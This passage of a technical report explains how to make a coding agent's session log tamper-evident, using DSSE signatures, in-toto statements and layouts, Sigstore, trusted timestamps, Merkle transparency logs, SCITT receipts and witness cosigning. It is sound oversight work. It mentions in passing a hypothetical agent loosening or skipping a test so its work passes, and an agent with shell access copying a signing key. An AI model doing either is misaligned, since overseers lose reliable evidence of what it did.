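DSSE encodes the payload in Base64, which represents arbitrary bytes as plain characters. If a database parses the envelope and writes it back with different spacing, the Base64 string doesn't change, so the signature stays valid. The same reformatting would invalidate a signature over a log stored as raw JSON.

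The verifier must decode the fields, rebuild the pre-authentication encoding, check the signature, confirm that it supports the type and parse the body, in that order. The rest of the program must receive the same bytes that passed the signature check. If it extracted the payload from the envelope again, an attacker could put two `payload` fields in the envelope and repeat the trick with the two exit codes.

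The signature does not cover the key identifier, so anyone who handles the envelope can change the identifier. A verifier may use it to decide which of its trusted keys to try first, but not to decide whom to trust, because an attacker could sign with their own key and supply the matching identifier. Moving the identifier into the signed payload would not help. The IETF's *Security Aspects of Key Identifiers* (2024), a draft about other signing formats, warns that software must then read the payload to find the key, and developers may act on the contents before verifying them.

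A signature also does not cover the other signatures in the envelope. An envelope with two signatures is equivalent to two envelopes with one each, so anyone can remove a signature unnoticed. A company that wants both the harness and a test server to sign must tell its verifiers to require both. DSSE lets a verifier require valid signatures from at least t of n trusted keys, and it counts distinct keys so that one signer can't meet the requirement by signing twice.

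### A statement about the commit

DSSE can carry any payload, but claims about software usually use the statement format of in-toto, a framework for recording how people and programs made a piece of software. *signing is for the bad days* (2026) traces the framework to Santiago Torres-Arias, who worked as a doctoral student on The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software updates securely, and published in-toto to supply what TUF lacked.

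in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives a statement four parts. `_type` identifies the version of the format, and `subject` lists the artifacts the statement is about, each with one or more hashes. `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, and `predicate` holds the claim itself. When the run in the example ends, the harness could sign this:

```
{
  "_type": "<URI for version 1 of the in-toto statement>",
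  "subject": [{
    "name": "parser fix",
    "digest": {"gitCommit": "9f2c41..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "<URI for the company's agent-session format>",
  "predicate": {
    "session": "0117",
    "harness": {"sha256": "c07d5e..."},
    "logEntries": 8,
    "logHead": {"sha256": "41be90..."},
    "testRuns": [
      {"entry": 3, "exit": 1},
      {"entry": 5, "exit": 0}
    ]
  }
}
```

The subject is the commit from step 6. According to Safety's *in toto attestation*, a later release of the format added predefined names for hash types, including `gitCommit`. A Git commit's identifier is already a hash of the files, the commit message and the identifiers of the commits before it, so the statement applies to exactly one version of the code. If the repository host later combines several commits into one, the new commit has a different identifier and the statement does not apply to it.

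Verifiers match subjects by hash alone, so the name "parser fix" does not affect the match, and the statement remains valid for a copy of the commit in another repository. When a subject has several hashes, a match on any one is enough. Listing a strong hash beside a broken one therefore does not protect a verifier that still accepts the old, broken hash function.

The same outer format can carry other predicates, such as the SLSA record of how a program was built, and it also suits bundles of logs. Bernstein's *audit dsse envelope* describes a tool that exports an agent's audit records as a set of files and signs an in-toto statement with one subject per file. An auditor can check an archived file against its signed hash without understanding the predicate.

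in-toto tells readers to ignore statement fields they don't recognise, unless the specification says otherwise, which lets formats grow but can hide a qualification. If the company later added `"testsSkipped": 1` to the predicate, an older verifier would ignore it and report an ordinary pass. A new field should therefore never be the only thing that turns good news into bad.

### What the auditor knows afterwards

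If the signature is valid and the key is the one the auditor expects from the company, she knows that someone with access to that key made this claim about this commit. She can also check any log the company later gives her against the signed count and head.

She still has to trust the signer for everything in the predicate, including the claims that this session produced the commit, that the harness had the stated hash and that the first test failed. The hash `c07d5e...` identifies the program the signer named but doesn't show that the company ran it.

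She also doesn't know whether the company signed a second statement about the same commit, with seven entries and a different head. If both statements surface with valid signatures, the contradiction is strong evidence against the company. But the company can prevent anyone from seeing both by showing one to its auditor and the other to its customers.

### Layouts: who does what, and in what order

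A single statement leaves the reader to decide what evidence would be sufficient. The original in-toto design (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) has the project's owner make that decision in advance and sign it. The owner's file, called a layout, lists the steps the software must pass through and the keys that may sign for each. The person or server that performs a step signs a record called a link, which lists the hashes of the files that went in (materials) and came out (products), along with the command and its output. Links predate the statement format, and in-toto has since drawn up enhancements to support statements in layouts too.

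For the coding agent, a layout might have four steps:

| Step | Key that may sign | Files that may go in | Files that may come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Repository host | None | `parser.py`, `test_parser.py` |
| Edit | Harness | The products of checkout | A changed `parser.py`; `test_parser.py` exactly as checked out |
| Test | Test server | The products of edit | None |
| Package | Release server | `parser.py` from edit | `parser.tar.gz` |

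The rules that connect the steps compare hashes. For the last step's material, the owner writes `MATCH parser.py WITH PRODUCTS FROM edit`. The verifier looks up `parser.py` in the release server's link and in the harness's link, and checks that the two hashes are equal. Rules apply in order, like firewall rules, and each one removes the files it accounts for from the list of files left to check. Under the in-toto (2023) specification, any files left after the last rule are allowed by default. Owners should therefore end each rule list with `DISALLOW *`, or extra files can enter unnoticed.

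To verify the product, the customer's installer checks the owner's signature on the layout and the layout's expiry date. For each step, it collects the links, discards those whose signatures fail, and checks that enough remain, since an owner can require several parties to perform the same step and report the same result. It then applies the rules and runs any inspections, which are extra commands the owner wants run on the finished product. An inspection here could unpack `parser.tar.gz` and compare the source file inside with the one the harness signed for.

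This catches several attacks. If an intruder replaces `parser.py` after the test, the release server's link shows a hash that the harness never reported. If someone skips the test, its link is missing, and the harness can't supply one because its key isn't valid for that step. If the agent loosened the test while editing, `test_parser.py` no longer matches the version from the checkout, which would settle one of the questions about step 4.

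But the layout in the table would accept a test that failed. The exit code is one of what in-toto calls byproducts, which the default verification ignores, so the owner has to add an inspection that requires exit code 0. Under in-toto's rules, verifiers only warn when the command differs from the expected one, because people use harmless options and because an attacker with the signer's key could forge the recorded command anyway. The option that skipped the empty-input test in the earlier example would therefore only produce a warning.

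A layout wouldn't preserve entry 3 either. It requires evidence that the right party tested the released files, and a link from the final, successful run meets that requirement. Each link's file name consists of the step's name and part of the signer's key identifier, so by default a second test run on the same server would overwrite the first run's link. Customers may care more about the final test than about an earlier failure, but an investigator who wants to know how the agent reached its result needs the log.

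Torres-Arias and colleagues reviewed 30 supply-chain attacks and incidents from 2010 to 2019 and estimated that the three in-toto deployments they studied could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. This is a retrospective estimate by in-toto's own designers, and it depends on assumptions about which keys each attacker would have held. The mechanism does fit many of the cases. In one, hackers broke into the Linux Mint project's website and directed visitors to a modified installation image. The project had signed every package in the image, but nothing verified the image as a whole. At Datadog, a monitoring company and one of the three deployments, in-toto's files took up about 19% of the package repository, and verification added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation.

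The framework depends on the owner's judgement, because in-toto checks software against whatever layout the owner signs, even one with no code review and an insecure build server. Its designers also assume that developers won't collude to introduce a flaw. An attacker can replay an old layout that hasn't expired, so the in-toto project recommends distributing layouts through TUF.

### Keeping the signing key

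All of this depends on who can use the private keys. The simplest option is to store a long-lived key in a file or configuration setting. This works unattended, but any program that can read the key can copy it and use it years later on another machine. That could include an agent with shell access. The in-toto project recommends separating the component that produces its records from the one that performs the step. Running a signing service under another user account would similarly keep the key out of the harness.

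A hardware key, such as a USB security key or a server's security module, computes signatures inside the device and doesn't release the private key. An intruder can't copy the key but may still be able to use the device. Torres-Arias and colleagues' list of real attacks includes getting a hardware module to produce a valid signature for a malicious package. Some devices require a touch for each signature, which suits a developer who approves a release once a week but not a harness that signs at all hours. In Datadog's setup, a developer signs the source code with a hardware key, and the automated pipeline signs the later steps with keys that stay online.

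Sigstore, a public service for signing software, removes the need for a long-lived key. For each signature, the harness creates a new key pair and obtains a login token from an identity provider, which verifies the identity of a user or automated job. The harness sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, normally valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to the identity. The harness then signs the statement and erases the private key.

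Fulcio publishes every certificate it issues in a certificate transparency log. A company can therefore search the log for certificates in its name that it never requested, much as website owners have done since the response to DigiNotar. Sigstore considered designs that work without Fulcio by tying a public key directly to the login token, which already proves the identity. It rejected them partly because identity providers keep no public record of the tokens they issue.

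The certificate identifies the signer, but the verifier must still know who should have signed. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python packages, displays attestations tied to identities of this kind, and under PyPI's *security model* users decide whether to trust an identity. Software can remember the first identity it sees for a package and flag a change, such as when `pypa/sampleproject` signed the earlier releases and `pypa/evil-sampleproject` signs the next. An auditor of agent logs could keep a similar list of the identities that should sign for each harness.

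### Why an expired certificate needs a trusted time

An auditor who checks a Sigstore signature after its certificate has expired needs evidence from someone other than the signer, such as a timestamping authority, that the signature existed before the expiry. Suppose the harness's certificate was valid from 10:00 to 10:10 on the day of the run, and the auditor checks the signature six weeks later. She can't reject every expired certificate, because Sigstore signatures would then be useless after ten minutes. But if she ignores the expiry, the short lifetime gives no protection, and anyone who kept a copy of the private key could sign a seven-entry log today. A date inside the statement doesn't help, since the signer writes it.

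The timestamp must cover the signature, because a timestamp on the log alone shows that the log existed by a certain time but not when somebody signed it. One participant in an Openwall (2026) mailing-list exchange argued that the authority need only timestamp the signature, the public key and the names of the algorithms, because the same signature would fail on any altered message. This is true if an outsider alters the message, but a signer using ECDSA, a widely used algorithm, can pick two messages in advance and construct a key for which a single signature is valid on both. Including the message's hash in the timestamp prevents this.

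Trusted time also helps with long-lived keys. Another question in the Openwall exchange was what should happen when an owner revokes a stolen key after an authority has stamped some of its signatures. If the owner knows that the theft happened on 1 October, verifiers can still accept signatures stamped in September and reject the rest. Without stamps, the thief can date new signatures to September, so verifiers have to distrust every signature made with the key. Owners often can't date a theft so precisely, and then some honest signatures fall in the doubtful period.

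| What the thief has | What they can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A long-lived key from a file | Sign any log as the company, from any machine | Revocation, once the company notices |
| Control of a machine with a hardware key | Have the device sign logs of their choice | Losing access to the machine |
| The private key behind a Sigstore certificate | Sign under that one identity | The certificate's expiry, if verifiers demand a trusted time |
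| The login account or a valid token | Obtain new certificates in the owner's name | The public log, if the owner searches it |
| The key for one in-toto step | Forge that step's link, such as a test result | The other steps' keys and rules |
| The owner's layout key | Replace the whole layout and approve any product | Keeping the key offline; requiring several owners to sign |

Torres-Arias and colleagues call a forged test result a "fake-check". In the running example, the test server's key is the most worrying one to lose, because a thief could use it to certify a pass that never happened without changing any files. Requiring links from two test servers would force the thief to steal two keys, but would do little to stop the company itself from forging a result if it owned both servers.

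### Shared keys and outside auditors

An outside auditor can't check the keyed chains described earlier without the secret key, and anyone with that key can forge them. Keyed chains suit a company that wants to detect tampering by its own staff, but evidence for outsiders needs a public-key signature.

HMAC and public-key signatures can work together. The predicate in Bernstein's statement includes the head of a log chained with HMAC, which uses a shared key, and the tool signs the whole statement with Ed25519, a public-key algorithm. An auditor without the HMAC key can verify the signature and the file hashes, but she can't recompute the chain. Once she has the signed statement, the company can give her the HMAC key at little risk. She could use it to compute a chain for a different log, but that chain would end in a different head, and she couldn't sign a statement containing it. The company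 should use a separate HMAC key for each log, so that she can't use a disclosed key to forge entries in a log that the harness is still writing.

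## Entering the record in a transparency log

The company can still sign one statement about the eight-entry run for its auditor and a different one for its customers. Publishing the statement in a transparency log makes this harder. The log operator regularly signs a short summary of the log, called a checkpoint. An outsider can use a checkpoint and a few hashes to verify that a record is in the log, or that a later version of the log contains an earlier one unchanged.

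In *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, Cox (2019) designs such a log for readers who distrust its publisher. The publisher might gain by leaving a record out, or by entering it and later removing it. A hash chain already lets readers check for both, but to prove that the head h₇ covers entry 3, the company has to hand over every later row. Arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree shortens the proof to about 30 hashes for a log of a billion records.

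### Building the tree

To keep the example small, suppose the log contains only the eight entries, each as a separate record. A shared log would also have records from other runs and companies between them.

Most transparency logs use the tree from Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, defined it for website certificates, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, added detailed steps for verifying proofs. Engineers usually cite these documents as RFC 6962 and RFC 9162. If dᵢ stands for the bytes of record i, its leaf hash is

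Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ dᵢ),

and each node above the leaves is the hash of the two nodes below it:

N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right).

With N(0–3) for the node over records 0 to 3, and R8 for the root over all eight, the tree looks like this:

```
                      R8
              /                \
          N(0-3)              N(4-7)
         /      \            /      \
     N(0-1)    N(2-3)    N(4-5)    N(6-7)
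      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     L0  L1    L2  L3    L4  L5    L6  L7
```

The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 ensure that no string of bytes can serve as both a leaf and an inner node. Without them, N(2–3) would be H(L2 ‖ L3), which would also be the leaf hash of a 64-byte record consisting of L2 followed by L3. Someone could then present a log of four such records with the same root as the real log of eight. The four records would be gibberish, but that would not reveal the forgery if the log was supposed to contain encrypted records.

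When the number of records n is not a power of two, the left part of the tree takes the largest power of two smaller than n, and the right part takes the rest. A log of five to eight records splits after record 3, so N(0–3) is the same hash in all four trees. Halving the list instead would split six records into 0–2 and 3–5, and eight into 0–3 and 4–7. Neither half of the smaller tree would appear in the larger one, so a proof connecting the two would need more hashes. The rule also gives each number of records exactly one tree shape. IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), which uses a similar tree, describes how each new leaf joins at the right-hand edge together with one new parent.

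At seven records, record 6 has no neighbour to pair with, so its leaf hash moves up unchanged and N(4–6) = H(0x01 ‖ N(4–5) ‖ L6). Some other designs, including Bitcoin's, pair the odd hash with a copy of itself. Under that rule, the seven-record log would have the same root as an eight-record log in which the agent made the same commit twice, and the root alone couldn't be used to tell which log was real.

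### Proving that entry 3 is in the log

Suppose the auditor has entry 3, the failed test, and a checkpoint containing R8. The log operator gives her the record's position and three hashes: L2, N(0–1) and N(4–7). She then works up the tree:

| What she computes | Result |
|---|---|
| H(0x00 ‖ d3) | L3 |
| H(0x01 ‖ L2 ‖ L3) | N(2–3) |
| H(0x01 ‖ N(0–1) ‖ N(2–3)) | N(0–3) |
| H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–7)) | R8, which must match the checkpoint |

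The verifier uses the record's position to work out which side each supplied hash goes on. For example, position 3 is 011 in binary. She reads the bits from right to left, placing the supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. If the tree's size is not a power of two, she also has to skip levels at the right-hand edge.

If the company shows her an altered entry 3 in which the test passed, her first hash won't match L3, and every hash she computes from it will also differ from the original. For her to still get R8, the company would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

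The three hashes are all she learns about the other records. L2 is the plain leaf hash of the neighbouring record 2, so she can test guesses against it if that record's contents are guessable. The random salts that protect deleted payloads also prevent this, provided the record contains the salted hash instead of the payload.

### Proving that nobody rewrote the log

Now suppose the auditor saved a checkpoint when the log had six records, just after the second test passed. Its root was

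R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–5)).

When the log reaches eight records, the operator sends her the new checkpoint with a consistency proof made up of N(4–5), N(6–7) and N(0–3). She uses these hashes to rebuild both roots:

H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–5)) must equal the R6 she saved.

H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ H(0x01 ‖ N(4–5) ‖ N(6–7))) must equal the new R8.

If both match, the first six records of the new log are the ones she already had a commitment to, and she can confirm this without seeing any of them.

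Weeks later, the company persuades the log operator to remove entry 3. Only seven records remain, so the operator adds a harmless one at the end to bring the count back to eight. The second edit now occupies the place of the failed test, and the left half of the tree becomes

N′(0–3) = H(0x01 ‖ N(0–1) ‖ H(0x01 ‖ L2 ‖ L4)).

This differs from N(0–3), so the new root, R8′, differs from R8. Anyone who saved R8 now has two roots for a log of the same size. An auditor who saved only R6 can ask for a consistency proof, and the operator must find three hashes A, B and C that satisfy

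H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ A) = R6 and H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B)) = R8′.

Unless the operator can find a collision in the hash function, C must equal N(0–3) to satisfy the first equation and N′(0–3) to satisfy the second. These values differ, so no proof exists, whatever the operator chooses for B.

The operator could instead sign a root that properly extends R6 and then serve a list of records that omits the failed test. But anyone who downloads the whole list and rebuilds the tree will get a different root from the one the operator signed.

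This works only if somebody saved a checkpoint covering entry 3 before the deletion. An operator could also show the auditor one tree and the company's customers another, which is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues do not specify defences against split views, but they say that without such defences users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Both kinds of proof stay short because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. With 32-byte hashes, the upper limits are:

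| Records in the log | Inclusion proof | Consistency proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 hashes, 96 bytes | 4 hashes |
| 1,000 | 10 hashes, 320 bytes | 11 hashes |
| 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 21 hashes |
| 1 billion | 30 hashes, 960 bytes | 31 hashes |

### From signed statement to stored proof

A checkpoint can be a very small text file. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification from the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), requires three lines and a signature. For the example, they would be:

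```
log.example.com/agents
8
<root hash in Base64>

— log.example.com/agents <signature>
```

The first line of a checkpoint identifies the log, the second says how many records it holds, and the third is the root. The verifier needs the number of records because it determines the shape of the tree. The specification forbids an operator from signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it signed earlier. If no consistency proof can connect two signed checkpoints, the operator has either broken that rule or lost control of its key.

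The company can log every entry separately, as in the tree above, or log the signed statement for the whole run as a single record. In a log that returns proofs straight away, a submission goes through the same steps in both cases:

1. The harness signs the record and sends it, or its hash, to the log.
2. The log's server checks the signature and applies its rules on what it accepts.
3. The server appends the record, computes the new root and signs a checkpoint.
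4. The server returns the record's position, an inclusion proof and the checkpoint.
5. The harness verifies all of these against the record it sent and stores them with it.

The harness should verify the proof immediately, while it can still resubmit the record. If it stores a bad proof unchecked, the company may not find out until an auditor rejects it. An auditor who has a valid proof and the log's public key can confirm the record's inclusion years later without contacting the log. Some proof files have room for extra data. The proof doesn't authenticate that data, so programmers shouldn't trust it, according to the documentation for one Go library on pkg.go.dev.

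### A promise to include a record

Certificate Transparency lets a log respond to a submission before adding it to the tree. A certificate authority submits a certificate with the chain of certificates linking it to a root that the log accepts. This requirement keeps out spam and makes some authority answerable for every record. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. Browsers can refuse certificates that arrive without SCTs, so authorities have a strong reason to log everything they issue.

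Authorities often put the SCT inside the certificate, so they need the log's signature before the certificate exists. They get it by submitting a precertificate, a signed document with the same contents. Laurie and colleagues treat the precertificate as a binding statement of intent, so an authority that wrongly issues one is as much at fault as if it had issued the certificate. The log entry that a recorder writes before an agent acts has a similar role.

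An SCT proves that the log accepted the certificate, but not that the certificate is in the published tree. To check that, somebody has to request an inclusion proof after the merge delay. If the operator can't provide one, the SCT is evidence that the operator broke its promise to include the certificate. Suppose a log with a one-day merge delay issued a similar promise for the record of the failed test at 10:00. The record could be missing from every published tree until 10:00 the next day without anyone having broken a rule, and it could stay missing after that if nobody requested a proof.

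Web browsers have a partial defence. As IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) notes, Certificate Transparency policies often require two or more SCTs for each certificate, so hiding a certificate may take several dishonest logs. An agent's harness can usually wait a few seconds for an actual inclusion proof, and a company that wants convincing evidence should require one.

### Tile-based logs and Rekor

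In older logs, a server computed each proof on request. In the newer design described in transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, the operator publishes the tree as small static files called tiles, and readers download the tiles they need and assemble the proofs themselves. The hashing and proofs are the same, but ordinary web caches can serve most of the reads, which makes a log cheaper to run.

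pkg.go.dev's *tiles* (2026) documents one implementation, in which a tile holds up to 256 hashes. A full tile represents eight levels of the tree but stores only the lowest, because readers can compute the rest. The software adds a hash to a tile only when that hash is permanent. This is another benefit of splitting the tree at powers of two, since later growth never alters a completed part. All eight leaf hashes in the example fit into 256 bytes of a single tile. In a log of a billion records, the path from a leaf to the root crosses four tiles, or about 32 kilobytes. That is much more than a 960-byte proof, but the reader can reuse the tiles for other records.

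Certificate logs have also begun to use tiles. C2SP's *The Static Certificate Transparency API* changes how readers fetch data but keeps the submission interface from the 2013 specification, even though Certificate Transparency version 2.0 formally made that specification obsolete.

Rekor is the transparency log of Sigstore, the signing service that issues ten-minute certificates. It has two public versions. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announced the tile-based second version, said that most users would move to it automatically, but Sigstore now plans to keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future. Version 2 is in production for projects that choose it, such as NVIDIA's AICR, which uses it by default according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. Version 2 requires changes in client software, as will the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures, and Sigstore hopes to limit the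 disruption by staying with version 1 for now.

A company that uses version 2 has to keep more of the evidence itself. The log returns an inclusion proof when it accepts a record, and Sigstore advises users to store that proof beside the signed file. The log no longer returns a signed time, so the harness must get one from a separate timestamping authority. Version 2 doesn't store attestations and has no search index. Sigstore also periodically freezes the public log and replaces it with a new one at a different address.

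Version 2 collects submissions for a few seconds and adds them as a batch. If each batch took three seconds and the harness waited for each of its eight records in turn, the run would take 24 seconds longer. The harness could avoid most of the delay by working while it waits, or by logging one statement at the end. Both shortcuts give the company more time to change a record before an outsider has a commitment to it.

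Outages create the same problem on a larger scale. Sigstore aims for 99.5% availability on the version 1 public instance, which allows nearly 44 hours of downtime a year. During an outage, a harness that requires an inclusion proof before acting would have to stop, while one that keeps running has to queue its records on the company's own machine.

Sigstore recently changed how version 2 handles DSSE envelopes, the format the harness used for its signed statement. Clients no longer send the whole envelope, and the log records it as a `hashedrekord`, an entry type that stores a hash instead of the content. This allows very large statements and hides their contents from the log operator, but it also hides them from anyone reading the log. If the company registered two statements about the same commit, one listing eight entries and the other seven, a reader would see only two hashes and have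 to ask the company for the text.

### SCITT: statements, policies and log receipts

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) extends the idea to signed statements about any product. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), an IETF standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines it. An issuer signs a statement about an artifact and submits it to a transparency service, SCITT's name for a log operator. The signature format is COSE, which is based on the binary encoding CBOR, but the statement inside can be an in-toto or SLSA document.

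The signed header must identify the issuer and the subject. In the example, the issuer could be the company and the subject could be session 0117. If the harness uses that subject for every entry about the session, an auditor with access to the log can find everything the company registered about it.

Before registering a statement, the service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy. The operator chooses the policy, which may accept every statement with a valid signature from a recognised issuer. But the operator must register in the log both the policy and the list of roots it trusts, so there is a record if the service starts accepting statements signed under a new root. The operator must also apply the most recent version of the policy and keep enough information for auditors to repeat the checks.

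A policy could require every harness statement to include a session number and a sequence number in its header, but it could not establish whether a test really failed. The service doesn't have to understand the payload, which the issuer may encrypt.

Once the statement is in the log, the service issues a receipt, which this report calls a log receipt to distinguish it from a signed record of an agent's action. It contains a signed inclusion proof that anyone with the service's public key can verify offline. Birkholz and colleagues compare CT's signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) to their own statements with receipts attached, but they don't mention an important difference in timing. A SCITT service must register a statement before it releases the receipt, while a CT log may issue an SCT first and add the certificate later.

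The standard's sample receipt covers the last record in a log of eight and contains three hashes. In the coding agent's log, that record would be the push at step 7, and the proof would be L6, N(4–5) and N(0–3). The client attaches the receipt to a part of the statement's header that the issuer's signature doesn't cover, so the signature remains valid. The client can register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts.

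Issuers can still register false statements, or register some and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This would stop the company from presenting a convenient test result that it had never logged, but not from withholding the failed test. Sequence numbers help because an auditor who finds statements 2 and 4 from session 0117 but not 3 can ask where the missing one is. The harness has to assign the numbers, because statements may not enter the log in the order the issuer signed them.

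The architecture is a finished standard, but IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), which defines the web interface for submitting statements and fetching receipts, was still a draft in May 2026. Until it is final, a harness written for one service may need changes to work with another.

### Public or private logs for agent records

An agent's records, unlike website certificates, are usually not meant for the public. Full entries in a public log would expose the company's commands, file names and test results, along with any passwords or customers' names they contain. The company could change an exposed password, but it would have no similar remedy for a customer's name because it could not retract the entry. If the log's operator removed the entry, the log's proofs would fail, and copies would survive elsewhere. Sigstore, for example, publishes a searchable copy of Rekor's public log on BigQuery, Google's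 data-analysis service.

Submitting only hashes removes most of this risk. SCITT lets an issuer sign a statement about a payload's hash when the payload is too large or sensitive to send. If the hash is salted, the company can still erase the payload later.

Hashing a record's contents leaves its metadata visible. A Sigstore certificate contains the signer's identity, which may be an employee's email address, and stays in the log after the employee leaves. Outsiders can also count a company's records and see roughly when they arrived. Forty agent sessions in one night, followed by a security release, would suggest to a competitor or attacker that the company had found a serious flaw. Birkholz and colleagues warn that comparing a log with the storage systems around it could reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products.

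An auditor who asks a server for the proof of record 3 also reveals to the operator which record interests her. If she fetches a tile instead, the operator learns only that the record is in a group of up to 256. If the company stored the proof when it logged the record, she doesn't need to send the server a request.

To hide the number and timing of its records, the company can keep its own private log and submit only the root to a public one, for example once an hour. It should submit a root even in hours when no agent ran, so that the schedule reveals nothing about activity. An auditor then needs two inclusion proofs, one from the entry to the private root and one from the signed private root to the public root. With a million records in the private log and a billion in the public one, the two proofs together contain 50 hashes, or 1,600 bytes.

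The private log should be one growing tree rather than a new tree each hour, so that the auditor can demand a consistency proof between any two published roots. No such proof can connect separate trees for 14:00 and 15:00, and the company could register two versions of the same hour and later choose between them.

| Arrangement | What the public can see | What nobody can take back | How entry 3 could still disappear |
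|---|---|---|---|
| Full entries in a public log | Everything | Commands, results, names and passwords | The company never submits it |
| Salted hashes in a public log | The signer, and the number and timing of records | Hashes and the signer's identity | The company never submits it, or withholds the payload |
| Private log with an hourly public root | The signer and one hash an hour | Roots and the signer's identity | The company removes it within the hour, or withholds the payload |
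| Private log alone | Nothing | Only what outsiders have copied | The company rebuilds the log, unless an outsider saved a checkpoint |

A private log without published roots makes sense when an outside firm runs it, or when auditors regularly collect its checkpoints. If the company runs the log and nobody else sees a checkpoint, its Merkle tree gives outsiders no more protection than a plain hash chain.

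Publishing a root every hour would probably be enough to protect the record of the failed test. If an agent can delete a database or move money, the company should publish a root every few minutes, or wait for an inclusion proof before letting a dangerous action run.

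## Holding the log operator to one history

If a log operator removes entry 3, no consistency proof can connect the new root to the checkpoints people have already saved. The operator can avoid this by keeping two trees and never showing both to the same person.

### Two trees that both verify

Suppose the harness sends the company's customer every test result as it happens, so the customer has entry 3 and a proof that it is in the log. Weeks later, an auditor arrives with no earlier checkpoint, and the company persuades the log operator to sign a checkpoint with root R8′ and show it only to her. This checkpoint is for the altered tree, which omits the failed test and ends with a harmless filler record.

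| | Customer's tree | Auditor's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, filler |
| Checkpoint | Size 8, root R8 | Size 8, root R8′ |
| Proof that the push is in the log | Verifies | Verifies |
| Proof that the log extends its first three records | Verifies | Verifies |
| The failed test | Present | Absent |

As the log grows, the operator adds each new record to both trees and gives each reader a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that reader saw. The auditor could even download all eight records, rebuild the tree and get R8′. Her checks all succeed because they compare one tree with the operator's signature on it.

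She has to compare checkpoints with the customer to detect the deception. They would then have two valid signatures from one log on different roots for size 8, which proves that the operator misbehaved or lost control of its key. If her checkpoint covers nine records, she can compute the root of the first eight from her own copy, or ask for a consistency proof that the operator can't produce. The operator has to keep showing them different trees for as long as the log runs, since showing her one of the customer's checkpoints would expose the deception.

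### Comparing checkpoints directly

Cryptographers use the term "gossip" for the exchange of checkpoints among users. Developers who use the Go programming language can already do this. Go's checksum database is a transparency log that holds the hashes of published packages, and Go's tools save its latest checkpoint on each developer's machine. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* lets a developer upload that checkpoint with one command and check whether it is consistent with the others Source Spotter has obtained. By 15 February 2026, Source Spotter had verified a tree of 50,138,204 records and listed no inconsistent checkpoints.

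The empty list is only mild evidence that the operator is honest, because the victim of a split view may never upload a checkpoint. Gossip also tends to happen after the developer has installed the package, and an attacker who controls her network can block the upload. With a private agent log, the customer and the auditor may not even know of each other, and the company has little reason to introduce them.

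### What a witness checks and signs

Sigsum, a transparency log project for signatures, made gossip part of the log by having witnesses countersign each checkpoint before users rely on it.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* defines the exchange. A witness stores the public keys of the logs it supports and, for each log, the latest checkpoint it has cosigned. It needs none of the records. When the example log grows from six records to eight, the operator sends each witness the old size, the new checkpoint and the consistency proof between the two. The witness then does the following:

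1. It checks that it knows the log and that the log's signature is valid.
2. It checks that six is the size it last cosigned. If not, it replies with the correct size so that the operator can send a different proof.
3. It verifies the proof from its stored root, R6, to the new root.
4. It stores the new checkpoint.
5. It returns a cosignature that includes the current time.

If the old and new sizes are equal, the roots must be identical, so a witness that has cosigned R8 will refuse R8′. It will also refuse any nine-record version of the auditor's tree because the consistency proof fails. It may keep the refused checkpoint, since the log's signature on it could be evidence of misconduct.

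The witness has to check the old size and store the new checkpoint as a single operation. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass the check, and the slower one could overwrite the checkpoint for a larger tree with one for a smaller tree. The stored checkpoint would then no longer cover the latest records, and the witness might accept a different continuation.

For the eight-record tree, a witness would sign this text:

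```
cosignature/v1
time 1790848800
log.example.com/agents
8
<root hash in Base64>
```

The time is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:00 UTC on 1 October 2026. According to *tlog cosignature*, the signature means that this was the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for this log by that time.

A witness doesn't check the content of the records. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, whose witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A witness would also cosign a tree in which entry 3 falsely recorded a passing test.

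### How many witnesses must agree

One honest witness is enough to prevent a split view if the customer and the auditor both require its cosignature. But any one witness might collude with the operator or go offline, so users usually accept a checkpoint cosigned by any k of n witnesses.

Suppose the customer and the auditor trust the same five witnesses, A to E, and each require three cosignatures. To show them conflicting trees, the log operator needs six cosignatures, but five honest witnesses provide at most five because each cosigns only one of the trees. If only A colludes with the operator, A can cosign both trees. The operator then shows the customer's tree to B and C and the auditor's tree to D and E, which gives each tree the three cosignatures it needs.

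With f dishonest witnesses, each tree still needs k − f honest ones, and no honest witness will cosign both. A split view is therefore possible when

2(k − f) ≤ n − f, which means f ≥ 2k − n.

Users who require signatures from k of n witnesses will accept no new checkpoints if n − k + 1 witnesses fail or refuse to sign. Old proofs stay valid, but a harness that waits for a cosigned checkpoint before acting would have to stop.

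| Cosignatures required from five witnesses | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Failures needed to stall the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
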